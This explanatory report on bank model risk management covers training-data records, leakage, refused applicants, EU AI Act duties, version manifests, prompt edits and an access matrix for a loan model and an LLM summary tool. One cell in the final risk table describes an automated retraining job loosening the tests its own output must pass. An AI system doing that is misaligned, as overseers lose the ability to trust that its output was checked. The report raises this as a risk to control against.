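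OSFI accepts proxy data and also synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records. The bank has to control the quality of both and document their sources and use. If only 40 borrowers over 70 have defaulted and a developer generates a thousand synthetic cases from those 40, the synthetic cases add little information about older borrowers. A validator who mistakes the synthetic cases for real loans will trust the model's predictions for this group too much.

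The PRA sets many of the same expectations in SS1/23. The data should suit the model's purpose and method, represent the customers the bank intends the model for, contain no inappropriate bias and comply with privacy law. The PRA goes further than OSFI on how banks should handle inadequate data. If the data do not represent the bank's customers, the bank should assess the effect, tell the model's users and reflect the extra uncertainty in the model's risk tier. Someone independent should validate any proxies or adjustments the developers used to compensate.

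SR 11-7 contained a similar passage, in which the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for a rigorous assessment of data quality and relevance, a documented justification for each proxy, and analysis of any data that did not represent the bank's portfolio. SR 26-2 mentions data only in passing. In the Federal Reserve's text, the quality of a model's inputs affects its inherent risk, testing may include a critical assessment of data quality and relevance, and validators look at how the developers selected the data. The text sets no expectations for lineage or representativeness. An American validator can still ask about both but has to explain why they matter for the particular model, whereas a Canadian validator can cite the guideline.

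### A data record for the loan model

None of these standards provides a template. The record below, with invented figures, is one way to meet them for the version of the loan model that the bank trains in December 2026.

| Entry | What the bank writes down | Error that a validator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Application system, repayment ledger and one credit bureau's monthly file, with a contact for each | The bureau changed how it counts missed payments halfway through the period |
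| Extraction date | 1 December 2026, with every input as it stood on the day the borrower applied | Inputs that changed after the bank made the loan |
| Population | 100,000 personal loans to salaried customers, opened from 1 November 2023 to 31 October 2025 | Use of the model for people outside this group, such as shopkeepers |
| Exclusions | 1,100 loans to the bank's own staff and 400 suspected frauds | Exclusions that make lending look safer than it was |
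| Definition of default | 90 days behind on a payment, or written off | An older system that counted default from 60 days |
| Observation window | 12 months from the opening of each loan | Recent loans that count as safe because they have had no time to default |
| Missing values | No bureau record for 3,000 borrowers; left blank, with a separate marker | Software that reads a blank as zero missed payments |
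| Transformations | Annual income is monthly pay × 12; debt ratio is debts ÷ annual income | Monthly pay that the software treats as annual, which makes the debt ratio twelve times too high |
| Proxies for protected traits | Ethnicity is not an input; postcode removed because it is closely linked to ethnicity | Another input, such as the borrower's branch, that carries the same information |
| Known gaps | No outcomes for 60,000 refused applicants; no loans made through the bank's phone app | Confident predictions about people with whom the bank has no experience |

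In the row on protected traits, "proxy" instead means an input that reveals something the bank should not use in its decisions, such as ethnicity. Removing the obvious input may not be enough, because a model with hundreds of inputs can often infer the same information from the others.

An exclusion that looks harmless can still distort the model. Suppose staff investigate a loan for fraud only after the borrower has stopped paying. All 400 suspected frauds are then defaults, and leaving them out lowers the default rate from 4.4% to 4.0%. The exclusion may be right if another system screens out fraud before applications reach the loan model. Without such a system, the model will underestimate the bank's losses.

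The observation window matters because developers want recent data. A borrower who took out a loan in September 2026 had a first payment due in October at the earliest, so could not be 90 days behind by 1 December. If the developers include September's loans and mark them as repaid, the model learns that recent borrowers almost never default.

The PRA wants documentation detailed enough for an outside expert to replicate a model's results. The expert would need the code, the settings and the data as well as the training-data record. The bank may be unable to write a comparable record for the language model that summarises accounts, because suppliers do not always disclose their training data.

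### Information from after the decision

Leakage occurs when training data contain information that the bank will not have when it uses the model. Suppose the repayment ledger has a field showing whether a borrower is on a repayment plan. Staff arrange these plans for borrowers who fall behind, so the field is always blank when someone applies for a loan. A developer who extracts the ledger on 1 December 2026 will find the field filled in for many older loans.

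If 3,000 of the 4,000 borrowers who defaulted have a plan, along with 500 of the 96,000 who did not default, the model learns that 86% of borrowers with a plan default (3,000 of 3,500), compared with 1.0% of those without one (1,000 of 96,500). In live use, no applicant has a plan for a loan that does not exist yet, so every applicant appears to be low-risk. If the model relied on this field alone, it would predict about 1,000 defaults among the next 100,000 borrowers, but about 4,000 would default. Other inputs would make the predictions differ between borrowers, but the average would still be far too low.

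The developers' tests would not reveal the problem. Loans held back for testing come from the same extraction and contain the same field, so the model would appear excellent. Testing on more recent loans would not help either if they also came from the December extraction.

According to the record's extraction entry, every input has its value from the day of application. A validator can test this, and catch the leak, by comparing the training data for 50 loans with the original application files. The validator can also compare the training data with this month's applications. The repayment-plan field is filled in for 3.5% of the training loans and for none of the applicants. During OSFI's consultation, firms asked how closely development data and live data have to match. OSFI set no threshold, but replied that reviewers should assess the match and that the acceptable difference depends on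 the model's risk rating.

Some leaks are harder to see, such as when the credit bureau overwrites its count of missed payments every month. The December extraction then gives the latest count instead of the count on the day of application. The values look plausible in both sets of data, so a reviewer can detect the error only from the dates. A bank that retrains monthly also has to repeat the check, since a developer can introduce a new leak whenever the extraction changes.

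### The applicants whom the bank refused

A bank sees whether a loan defaults only if it makes the loan. The training data therefore describe the people whom earlier models and loan officers approved, but the bank will use the model on everyone who applies.

Suppose 5,000 applicants had two recent missed payments. Loan officers refused 4,500 of them and approved the other 500, mostly because these applicants could show large savings at another bank. Nobody entered the savings in the application system. Of the 500 borrowers, 25 defaulted, so a model trained on these loans predicts a 5% chance of default for applicants with two recent missed payments.

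If the bank uses the model to decide and accepts anyone with a predicted default risk below 6%, it will approve applicants like the 4,500. If their true default rate is 15%, 675 of 4,500 such borrowers will default, while the model predicts 225. The bank could not have found this error by testing the model on past loans, because those loans include nobody from this group.

Lenders can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved using methods called reject inference. The simplest method gives each refused applicant the default rate of similar approved ones, which here would repeat the misleading 5%. The bank could instead ask the credit bureau how the people it refused did on loans from other lenders. These proxy data have their own bias, because applicants who found another lender may be safer than those who did not.

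The bank can get more reliable evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it made 300 loans of $8,000 each and 15% defaulted, the 45 defaults would cost it up to $360,000 before recoveries. The bank would also have to justify lending to people it suspects cannot repay.

Monthly retraining can widen a gap in the training data. If one version wrongly rates self-employed applicants as too risky, the bank stops lending to them. Later training sets then contain fewer and fewer of their loan outcomes, which are the evidence that could correct the mistake.

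### Lineage, quality and representativeness

Traceable data can still be incorrect, and even data that is both traceable and correct may not describe the people the model will assess. Suppose the bank starts to offer loans through a phone app. Its existing records come from branches, where staff copied each borrower's income from a payslip and a second employee checked it. These records have good lineage and quality. But the app's customers are younger and more often have irregular work, so the branch records do not represent them.

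The bank might then buy 50,000 loan records from an app-based lender that has closed. These borrowers look much more like the new customers, and the amounts agree with bank statements wherever anyone checks. The data may be accurate and representative, but their lineage is missing. Nobody can explain whether the lender recorded income before or after tax, and the bank needs to know that to calculate income the same way for new applicants.

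Data the bank collects through its own app may have complete lineage but still be of poor quality. For example, the record might show that customers typed in each income figure themselves, but some of them entered monthly pay where the app asked for annual pay.

Cleaning data can also make it less representative. OSFI asks for regular checks on outliers, missing values and consistency, and for controls on how the bank cleans its data. If developers delete every loan with no recorded income, the remaining data are complete, but the deleted loans will mostly belong to people without payslips, who will still apply for loans. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a discussion with firms, similarly warns that models are often tested on clean data and then used in messier conditions, so the test results can be too optimistic.

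In the same slides, the PRA warned that AI models are particularly prone to overfitting, which means learning chance features of the training data as if they were general patterns. The risk is greater when the data do not represent the target population. Developers usually check for overfitting by splitting their data at random, for example fitting the model on 80,000 loans and testing it on the other 20,000. The PRA pointed out that this check may miss the problem when the data are unrepresentative, because both parts come from the same sample.

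For the bank's branch loans, the test might show that the predicted and actual default rates are both 4.0%. This is good evidence that the model works for branch customers, but not that it works for the app's customers, who might default at 7%. The PRA noted that large and varied datasets often reduce overfitting, but here only the variety would help, because another 400,000 branch loans would make the model more precise for branch customers without improving its predictions for anyone else.

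A validator can look for this problem without waiting a year for outcomes, by comparing the ages, incomes and types of employment in the training data with those of last month's applicants. SS1/23 supports this check, because the PRA wants the inventory to record a model's operating boundaries, essentially the range of the data behind its estimates. Boundaries are especially useful for a model built from decision trees. If the highest income in the training data is $150,000, the trees cannot distinguish an income of $400,000 from one of $150,000, and the output doesn't show that the higher income is outside the range of the training data.

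### How far back to trace the data

Firms told OSFI that tracing data across an institution's systems would be difficult, and asked how much traceability it wanted. The objection is reasonable, because an income figure may start on a payslip, pass through the application system and a data warehouse, and reach the developers in a table that another team built for marketing. Some of these systems may be decades old, and a model with 300 inputs could have a separate history like this for each one.

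OSFI did not change the guideline. It replied that, as good practice, institutions should understand how they capture the data and what transformations they apply before modelling. The rigour should depend on the model's risk rating and on how important each piece of data is to the model. Firms also asked whether they should assess lineage separately from model risk. OSFI said they should treat lineage as a factor in model risk, along with accuracy, representation and timeliness.

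For the loan model, which is in the top tier, the bank might trace the 20 most influential inputs back to the form or system where each began, and the other 280 only as far as the data warehouse. For a low-tier model that forecasts demand for cash at branches, it might trace no inputs beyond the warehouse. This makes the work manageable, but the bank cannot be sure which inputs are influential until it has fitted the model, and the ranking can change with each monthly retraining. An input ranked 150th in November may be fifth in December. Such a jump is a good reason to trace the input, since leakage is one possible cause.

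OSFI also expects a review after significant data changes, including new sources, changed definitions and shifts in quality. A bank cannot carry out these reviews unless it knows when a source has changed, so even the less important inputs need enough lineage to identify the supplier or team that controls them.

### Keeping the data and deleting them

To replicate a version of the loan model exactly, the bank needs the data it used to train that version. But UK and EU law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in some circumstances, so a former borrower may ask the bank to delete a loan record that it used to train several versions.

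The right has exceptions, including one for data that a firm must keep by law. A bank may well have a legal duty to keep its account records, but it is less clear that the duty covers copies in a training set. SS1/23 sets out supervisory expectations, so a bank would be unwise to assume that the PRA's wish for replicable models overrides a valid request.

Each monthly retraining uses loans from a 24-month period that moves forward by one month each time, so a single loan appears in 24 successive training sets. If the bank saves a full copy of the training set for every model version, it has to find and delete a borrower's record in 24 copies. It could instead store each loan once and keep a list of the loans that each version used.

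If a bank replaces names with codes but can still connect the codes to people, the data remains subject to the right to deletion, though the codes do reduce the harm from a data breach. Truly anonymous data would be exempt, but a detailed loan history is hard to make anonymous without changing the values the model needs.

One workable compromise is to delete the record, log the date and the versions affected, and accept approximate replication. If 12 of the 100,000 borrowers' records have been deleted, a validator can refit the model on the other 99,988 and check that the predictions stay within an agreed tolerance. This is weaker evidence than an exact match, because a small discrepancy could come from either the deletions or an undocumented change in the code. The bank can reduce this doubt by doing an exact replication of each version when it first trains the model, before any deletion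 requests arrive, and keeping the result. The next month's version will not use the deleted records.

EU law is stricter about the data a bank might use to test for discrimination. With limited exceptions, the AI Act leaves data-protection law unchanged. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act allow providers to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity and health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later validator may therefore be able to read the results of the bias test but not repeat it on the same data.

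### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The standards discussed so far call for good data mainly because bad data can harm the bank. The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, is legally binding and also protects the applicant. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud. The loan model is therefore high-risk if the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan in the EU. A bank that builds its own model is also its provider, and the duties on data fall mainly on providers.

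The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text on data governance. Training, validation and testing data must suit the system's purpose and represent the people concerned well enough. The provider must keep errors and gaps out of the data "to the best extent possible", a qualification that matters because no bank could promise perfect records. The data must also reflect the setting where the provider intends the system to be used, so data from German borrowers may not be enough for a model intended for Portugal.

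The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The European Commission's text emphasizes cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This closely describes the loan model, since each month's approvals determine whose outcomes the bank can later use for training.

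According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation must also describe the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and the methods of labelling and cleaning. For the loan model, labelling means deciding which loans count as defaults. The record in the table above covers most of this. To satisfy Article 10 as well, the bank would have to add its original purpose for collecting the personal data, the steps it took against bias, and its plans for dealing with known gaps in the data.

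Annex IV calls for a description of the training data, which the bank can provide without keeping every borrower's record. This requirement is therefore easier to reconcile with deletion requests than the PRA's expectation of replicable results. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, according to the consultancy ADVISORI's *Precise technical documentation for EU AI Act compliance*. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the documentation.

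The duties for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The EU delayed them mainly because the technical standards that firms need to show compliance were not ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

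A system lawfully in use before the deadline can stay in use without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. The preamble to the amending regulation does not address routine retraining. A bank could argue that fitting the same model to another month of branch loans does not change the design. That argument would be harder if the bank also added data on the app's customers and a dozen new inputs.

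## Identifying and reproducing a version, prompts included

A bank cannot decide whether a model has changed until its staff agree on what the model consists of. By "the October loan model", a developer may mean the file of decision trees that the October training run produced. A validator may mean everything that turned an application into an approval or a refusal that month, including the cut-off the credit department chose. If the credit department moves the cut-off, the developer will report that the model is unchanged, and the validator will disagree.

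People discussing a model can avoid confusion by referring to its version. A version is one fixed combination of data, code, parameters, settings and, for a language model, prompts. Two people are discussing the same version only if all of these match.

### The parts of the loan model

The loan model has nine parts that a bank needs to fix. The details in the table are invented.

| Part | October version | Effect of a difference |
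|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | 100,000 past loans, extracted on 1 October 2026 | A later extraction includes corrections that the credit bureau has made since |
| Feature code | Turns raw records into inputs, such as missed payments in the past 12 months | A count over 24 months makes some borrowers look riskier |
| Training code | Fits the trees and holds back some loans for testing | The trees learn from different loans |
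| Hyperparameters | 400 trees, each at most four questions deep; η = 0.05 | Deeper trees follow the training data more closely |
| Random seed | 1701 | Each tree learns from a different random sample of loans |
| Software libraries | The exact release of the boosting program and of the programs it relies on | A new release may treat blanks differently |
| Fitted parameters | The questions and numbers in the 400 trees | The same applicant gets a different prediction |
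| Calibration | No adjustment to the log-odds | All predictions move up or down |
| Decision threshold | Refuse at a 6% chance of default or above | Different people get credit |

Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training. The seed is the number the program uses to generate its random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. Calibration adjusts the trees' output so that predicted default rates match actual ones.

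To score an old application again, the bank needs only five of the nine parts: the feature code, the fitted parameters, the calibration, the threshold and the libraries that run them. It needs the data snapshot, the training code, the hyperparameters and the seed only if it wants to refit the trees.

The threshold is the easiest part to leave out of the record, because the credit department may set it in a separate system. Suppose 10,000 people apply in November, and the model gives 600 of them a chance of default between 5% and 6%. If the bank lowers the threshold from 6% to 5% on 1 November but keeps the October trees, a record that covers only the trees would show no change. The predictions stay the same, but the bank now refuses those 600 people, which at $8,000 each is $4.8 million of lending.

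Calibration can have the same effect. If the bank finds more defaults than predicted and adds 0.2 to every applicant's log-odds of default, an applicant with a predicted 5.2% chance of default moves to 6.3%. With the threshold still at 6%, the bank now refuses this applicant, even though the trees haven't changed.

### Hashes, manifests and rollback

A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, is better evidence of what the file contains than a name such as "loan_model_final_v2", because anyone with access can overwrite the file and keep the name. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters whether the file holds a single threshold or 100,000 loans. The same contents always give the same code, and changing even one digit gives a different one.

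The bank calculates a hash for each of the nine parts and lists the hashes in a manifest, a small file that also records where the bank keeps each part. It then hashes the manifest and uses the result as the version's identifier. If someone changes the threshold from 6% to 5%, the threshold's hash changes, so the manifest changes, and the version gets a new identifier even though the other eight parts are the same.

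A hash shows only that two files differ, not how, and nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so the bank has to keep the files as well. Hashes can also give false alarms. The same 100,000 loans in a different order produce a different hash, so the developers should sort the loans before they calculate it. When the bank deletes a former borrower's record on request, the hash of the training data will no longer match, even if nothing else has changed.

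Each lending decision needs a link to the manifest. When the loan model scores an application, the bank's software should save the time, the version's identifier, the input values, the prediction and the result. It should save the input values themselves rather than a pointer to the credit bureau's file, because the bureau may later update the file.

The manifest also makes a rollback safer, when the bank withdraws a faulty version and returns to an earlier one. Suppose the November version counts missed payments over 24 months, while the October version counted them over 12. If the technology staff restore October's trees but leave November's feature code, the trees will receive two years of missed payments and score them as if they were one year's. Restoring everything in the October manifest avoids this. A rollback does not correct decisions the bank has already made, but the saved identifiers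 let staff find every application the faulty version scored.

### Tracing a refusal

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant on 14 October. On 20 November she complains that she has never missed a payment, but by then the bank is using the November version.

The staff look up her application and find the identifier of the October version, a prediction of 6.4%, a threshold of 6% and one missed payment among the inputs. They fetch the files listed in the October manifest, recalculate the hashes and confirm that the files are unchanged. They score the saved inputs again and get 6.4%. The model therefore worked as the bank's records describe, and the staff can check the inputs next.

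The credit bureau confirms that it put another person's missed payment on her file and corrected the mistake on 28 October. With no missed payments, the October version gives her a 3.4% chance of default, so the bank would have approved the loan. The bank can now reconsider her application and ask the bureau whether the same mistake affected other applicants.

Without the version record, the staff might have run the saved inputs through the November version. If the result had been 5.8%, they would have concluded that the October version was too harsh, and might have missed the bureau's error.

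### The inventory fields in Canada

OSFI sets out the minimum that a firm should record about its models in an appendix to E-23.

| Models | Fields |
|---|---|
| Every model that the firm identifies | ID; name, with a description of key features and use; risk rating; owner; developer; origin, such as in-house or vendor |
| In addition, every model with more than negligible risk | Version; date of deployment; reviewer; approver; dependencies; data sources and description; approved uses; limitations; date of the latest review; monitoring status; date of the next review |

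These fields help a bank govern the model by showing whom to call when it fails, who approved it, and whether anyone is using it for an unapproved purpose. They are not enough to reproduce the October refusal. An entry might read "version 2026.10, deployed 3 October", but OSFI's list has no field for the feature code, the seed, the libraries or the threshold.

The version number may also be ambiguous. If the bank assigns version numbers only to the trees, 2026.10 covers both decisions made with a 6% threshold and decisions made with a 5% threshold. The deployment date is not enough to identify the version either. If the bank installed the October version in its branches on 3 October and in its phone app on 6 October, the date alone would point to the wrong version for someone who applied through the app on 4 October.

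A bank can solve this without lengthening its inventory by entering the manifest's identifier in the version field. The dependencies field can then list the other models and outside services the loan model relies on. OSFI also expects firms to monitor external dependencies for changes such as version updates, and they can do that only if they know which releases they were using before.

### What Singapore's central bank found

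*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (MAS, 2024) reports that most banks had expanded their documentation so that other people could reproduce and audit the development of an AI model. The banks usually recorded the datasets and their sources, how the data was checked and processed, and how developers split it for training and testing. For training, the records could include the code, the software packages and their versions, the hyperparameters and how developers chose them, and the random seeds.

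Most of the banks also gave developers a template to fill in, typically designed by the model risk management team. The templates could vary between business areas and require more information for riskier models. Banks had set up version control systems, which save successive versions and track the differences between them. These covered data, hyperparameters and fitted parameters as well as code, and let a bank return to an earlier version.

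MAS's list covers most of the loan model's nine parts but does not specifically mention the calibration or the decision threshold. That is understandable, because the list is about reproducing a model's development, and a bank may choose its threshold afterwards. But a bank that recorded only the items on the list could be unable to explain the 600 refusals in November.

In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines that made this practice an expectation. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, firms were to document AI development well enough for others to reproduce and audit it. The proposals listed this among the lifecycle controls, and the lifecycle expectations in the final guidelines apply from October 2028.

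### Exact and statistical reproduction

Exact reproduction means getting the identical result, so the loan model gives the refused applicant 6.4% again, to the last decimal place. Statistical reproduction means getting a result that is close enough for the purpose, so a second training run may produce trees that differ in detail but predict about the same default rates and perform about as well.

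Reproducing a score exactly is fairly easy if the bank has kept the fitted trees, because scoring only adds up stored numbers. Reproducing the trees themselves is harder, because computers round results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that divides the training among several processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The difference is usually harmless, but if two questions are almost equally good at separating defaulters from other borrowers, it can determine which one goes into a tree. Every later tree then corrects a slightly different set of errors.

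A validator who wants to know whether the developers' method is sound can accept a refitted model that matches the original statistically. Suppose both models predict an average default rate of 4.0% for 10,000 applicants, and almost all individual predictions are within 0.1 percentage points of the originals. 40 applicants near the threshold might still get a different decision. A bank answering a complaint from any of those 40 needs the original trees.

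The bank should therefore keep the fitted parameters of every version it has used, even if it can refit the model. For a gradient-boosted model this needs little storage, since a few hundred small trees take up far less space than the training data.

### A version of the account summaries

The language model that summarises borrowers' accounts needs a different record, because the bank did not train it and may be unable to get its parameters. The bank can still record the prompts and settings it controls.

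The system prompt contains the standing instructions, such as to list every missed payment in the past two years. The bank's software inserts the details of each account into a template. If the template has no space for repayment plans, the language model's summaries cannot include them, even if the system prompt contains an instruction to do so. The software may also retrieve documents, such as the bank's definition of arrears, and add them to the prompt. An employee who edits that definition can change the summaries without editing the system prompt or template, or knowing that the system uses the document.

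Tools are programs that the language model can call, such as one that searches the repayment ledger. If the search returns only the latest 50 transactions, the summary may leave out older missed payments.

Sampling settings control how the language model chooses its words. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, giving each candidate a probability. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable candidate, while at higher temperatures it chooses less probable ones more often. Another setting limits the length of the output, and a low limit could cut off the last line of a summary.

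The last part is the supplier's identifier for the language model. Some identifiers refer to one dated release and others to the newest release, so the bank should use a dated one if the supplier offers it. Even then, the bank cannot hash parameters it does not have, so it must rely on the supplier not to change the release unannounced.

The bank may be unable to produce the same summary again, so it should save the summary the credit officer read and the account details the language model received. This creates more copies of borrowers' personal data. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework for examiners suggests that data governance may extend to the new data a system creates through prompts, outputs and logs. The bank can limit the copying by keeping the blank template in the version record and the completed prompts in the decision log, where they can have a separate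 deletion date.

### How far repeated outputs vary

In *LLM Output Drift*, IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured how often language models give the same output when they repeat a financial task. They ran five models on three tasks at two temperatures, 16 times for each combination, or 480 runs in total. In the first task, the models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages that the software retrieved. In the second, they wrote a client message with a summary and a fixed disclaimer. In the third, they turned a question into a database query.

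The table gives the share of runs with identical output, counting even a one-character difference as a mismatch.

| Language model | Client summary, temperature 0 | Questions on reports, temperature 0 | Questions on reports, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 56.3% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 87.5% | 56.3% | 25.0% |
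| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The database queries were stable at temperature 0 for every model except GPT-OSS-120B, which again reached only 12.5%. Stability therefore depends on the task as well as the model. A query or a message with fixed fields leaves less room for variation than an open question about a long report, and a free-form account summary probably falls between them.

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, because larger ones are inherently less consistent. The evidence is thin. They tested only one model of 120 billion parameters, and one of the two small models that did best, Granite, is IBM's own. They also cite research by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model of 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers in 1,000 identical runs at temperature 0. This happened mainly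 because the server processed requests in batches of varying size, which changed the arithmetic slightly. The company got the same answer every time after rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. A large model's inconsistency may therefore come from how a supplier runs it.

Sixteen runs are too few to show that a model never varies. Even for the models whose outputs matched in all sixteen, the 95% confidence interval for consistency starts at 80.6%, so up to about one output in five could differ.

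Consistency does not make a summary correct either, as the researchers acknowledge. A language model that leaves out the same missed payment 16 times scores 100%. The test is also too strict for some purposes, because it counts "missed two payments" and "two missed payments" as different outputs. The researchers therefore compared the facts in the outputs as well, counting a mismatch if the sources differed or if a number differed by more than 5%. That tolerance would suit some of the bank's figures better than others, since it would catch a change from two missed payments to three but not an increase in the borrower's debts from $10,000 to $10,400.

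The bank could use statistical reproduction for its account summaries, with its own test of whether they include the facts that matter. Suppose the summaries omitted a missed payment for 2 of 1,000 test accounts when the bank approved the version. If the bank repeats the test and finds 3 omissions, chance can easily explain the difference. If it finds 15, something has probably changed, even if every hash in the bank's manifest still matches, and the supplier's model is the first thing to check.

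Banks can record much of what researchers record. Khatchadourian and Franco saved their software versions, sampling settings, prompts, a hash of each output, and identifiers for the documents and passages that the software retrieved. Saving the passages themselves lets a reviewer check months later what text the language model received, even if someone has since revised the source document.

### What kind of change is a prompt edit?

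A lender might make three edits to its system prompt for account summaries. The first corrects a spelling mistake. The second tells the language model to leave out missed payments that are more than a year old. The third tells it to end each summary by recommending whether to approve the loan.

A bank could treat every edit as a change of model, so that all three edits would need independent review. The system prompt helps determine how the tool summarizes account data, so it is part of the method, much as the trees are part of the loan model. The second edit supports this approach because it could hide a borrower's bad record from the credit officer. But waiting three weeks for approval of a corrected spelling would discourage staff from fixing prompts, or tempt them to put new instructions in a retrieved document that nobody reviews.

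The usual software tests and sign-off are enough for the spelling correction, but not for the second edit. The business unit will probably prefer to call any prompt edit a configuration change, because the supplier's parameters stay the same and the bank has only adjusted a setting. Handling the second edit this way would repeat the mistake of treating the loan model's threshold as a minor setting, when moving it by one percentage point led the bank to refuse 600 people.

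The third edit changes what the tool is used for, because the credit officer now receives advice on the decision instead of a description of the account. The bank has to reconsider whether the tool is suitable for this purpose and whether its risk tier is still right, even if the summaries are as accurate as before. A test for omitted payments would not be enough, because it does not measure the quality of the recommendations.

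The definitions that MAS proposed in 2025 help separate these cases. In Baker McKenzie's summary, a model converts assumptions and data into outputs, a system can combine one or more models with other components, and a use case is the real-world setting where a firm uses them. Under these definitions, all three edits arguably change the system but not the supplier's model, and the third also changes the use case. A bank's policy should therefore require approval for more than just changes to the model, because otherwise the business unit could claim that prompt edits never need approval.

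Supervisors have written little about prompts directly. The OCC's framework mentions them as a source of new data, which is a different concern from controlling edits to them. In the Bank of England's more relevant *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members suggested that firms manage risk for the whole AI system, including its prompts and the documents it retrieves, and test both the parts and the whole, because a firm or its supplier can update one part separately. A prompt that works well with one release of a language model may work badly with the next. These are the members' views and do not indicate future policy by the Bank or the FCA.

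Under OSFI's guideline, changes to algorithms, parameters or "supporting operational components" should all lead to a model review. The guideline does not mention prompts, but a system prompt fits at least the last category, so a Canadian bank has little room to avoid review by calling a prompt edit configuration. An American bank has more freedom, because SR 26-2 excludes the tool. Under the OCC's framework, the bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, before deployment and again after a material change. The third edit would make the original description of the account summaries wrong.

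The most workable approach is to separate recording an edit from approving it. Every edit, including the spelling correction, creates a new version with its own manifest, because recording it takes almost no effort and nobody can be certain beforehand that a small edit is harmless. Approval depends on how the edit affects the summaries and their purpose. The bank can run the old and new prompts on the same 1,000 test accounts and compare the facts in the summaries. The owner could approve the spelling correction if the differences are within the normal variation between runs. The second edit would need independent review, and the third would also need new approval for the use. The bank's policy must still state who may make such edits and how large an effect requires each level of approval. It should also cover templates, retrieved documents and tools, because otherwise an employee could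 introduce the second edit through the bank's definition of arrears.

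## Who may change a model: access and separation of duties

A rule that changes need approval works only if the bank's systems block unapproved changes. Suppose the October loan model passes validation, and someone with access to the live system then adjusts its calibration, so the bank makes loans it would otherwise have refused. The validator's report on file now describes a model the bank no longer uses.

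Model risk comes from authorised staff as well as outsiders, but banks usually treat access as a security matter and concentrate on keeping outsiders away from their systems and customer data. A developer who corrects an error in the live model may well improve it, but has still replaced a tested version with an untested one. Security staff would see nothing unusual, because an authorised employee logged in from an office computer.

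### What supervisors ask for

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to put a model's code under "rigorous quality and change control procedures". Banks were to let only approved parties alter the code, and to log every change for audit. A useful log entry gives the old and new values, the time, and who made and approved the change. The agencies included these controls in ongoing monitoring, which they counted as part of validation, so the technology department was not solely responsible for access.

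In the same passage they warned that spreadsheets and ad hoc databases are particularly prone to model risk. They did not explain why, but access is one likely reason. Anyone who can open a spreadsheet can often overwrite a formula, and the file may keep no reliable record of who did it.

The passage refers only to code. The loan model's trees, calibration and threshold may all be stored in a database, where someone can change them without changing the code. A bank that followed the passage literally could restrict access to its code and still leave the database unprotected.

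The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 has no equivalent sentence. It recommends clear roles and accountability, including for conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. An American validator who wants to keep developers out of the live system can argue from that principle but can no longer quote a specific expectation.

The British and Canadian supervisors put more weight on how changes are approved. In its draft principles, *Appendices to CP6/22* (2022), the PRA proposed that firms have policies that name who approves model changes, set criteria for judging how material a change is, and set out the steps for material changes. The senior manager accountable for model risk might also have to ensure that systems protect data integrity. OSFI expects firms to run models in an environment with change control and to document the deployment steps, each person's responsibilities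 and the hierarchy of approvals. It also expects standards for data access, but does not specify who may alter code.

### An access matrix for the loan model

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. The person who writes a change to a model should not also be able to approve it and put it into use. The matrix below shows one way to divide the right to make changes. It leaves out read access because validators need to read nearly everything and loan officers very little. The prompts in the matrix are those used by the language model that summarises accounts.

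| Role | Training data | Code | Parameters | Threshold | Prompts | Production | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Proposes | Proposes | Proposes | No | Proposes | No | No |
| Validator | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Approver | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves | No |
| Deployment engineer | No | No | No | No | No | Installs | No |
| User (credit department) | No | No | No | Proposes | No | No | No |
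| Automated retraining job | Proposes | No | Proposes | No | No | No | No |

Production is the live system. Proposing a change means preparing it in a separate copy. The change has no effect on production until the approver accepts it and the deployment engineer installs it.

Validators cannot change anything, because they would then be checking their own work. If a validator finds that the code reads a blank as zero missed payments and fixes the code, nobody independent is left to check the fix. The PRA's draft similarly kept validators out of all development work.

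Nobody in the matrix can change the logs either. Anyone who could edit them could hide any other change, and an approver could backdate an approval. The bank's software should write the entries automatically to storage that a team outside the lending business controls.

The remaining forbidden cells each carry a risk of their own.

| Part | Developer | Deployment engineer | User | Retraining job |
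|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Allowed to propose | Could load test records instead of real loans | Could mark a favoured customer's default as repaid | Allowed to propose |
| Code | Allowed to propose | Could patch an error during installation, so that the live code is no longer the tested code | Could make the code ignore small missed payments | Could loosen the tests that its own output has to pass |
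| Parameters | Allowed to propose | Could install trees that nobody has reviewed | Could lower the predictions for one branch | Allowed to propose |
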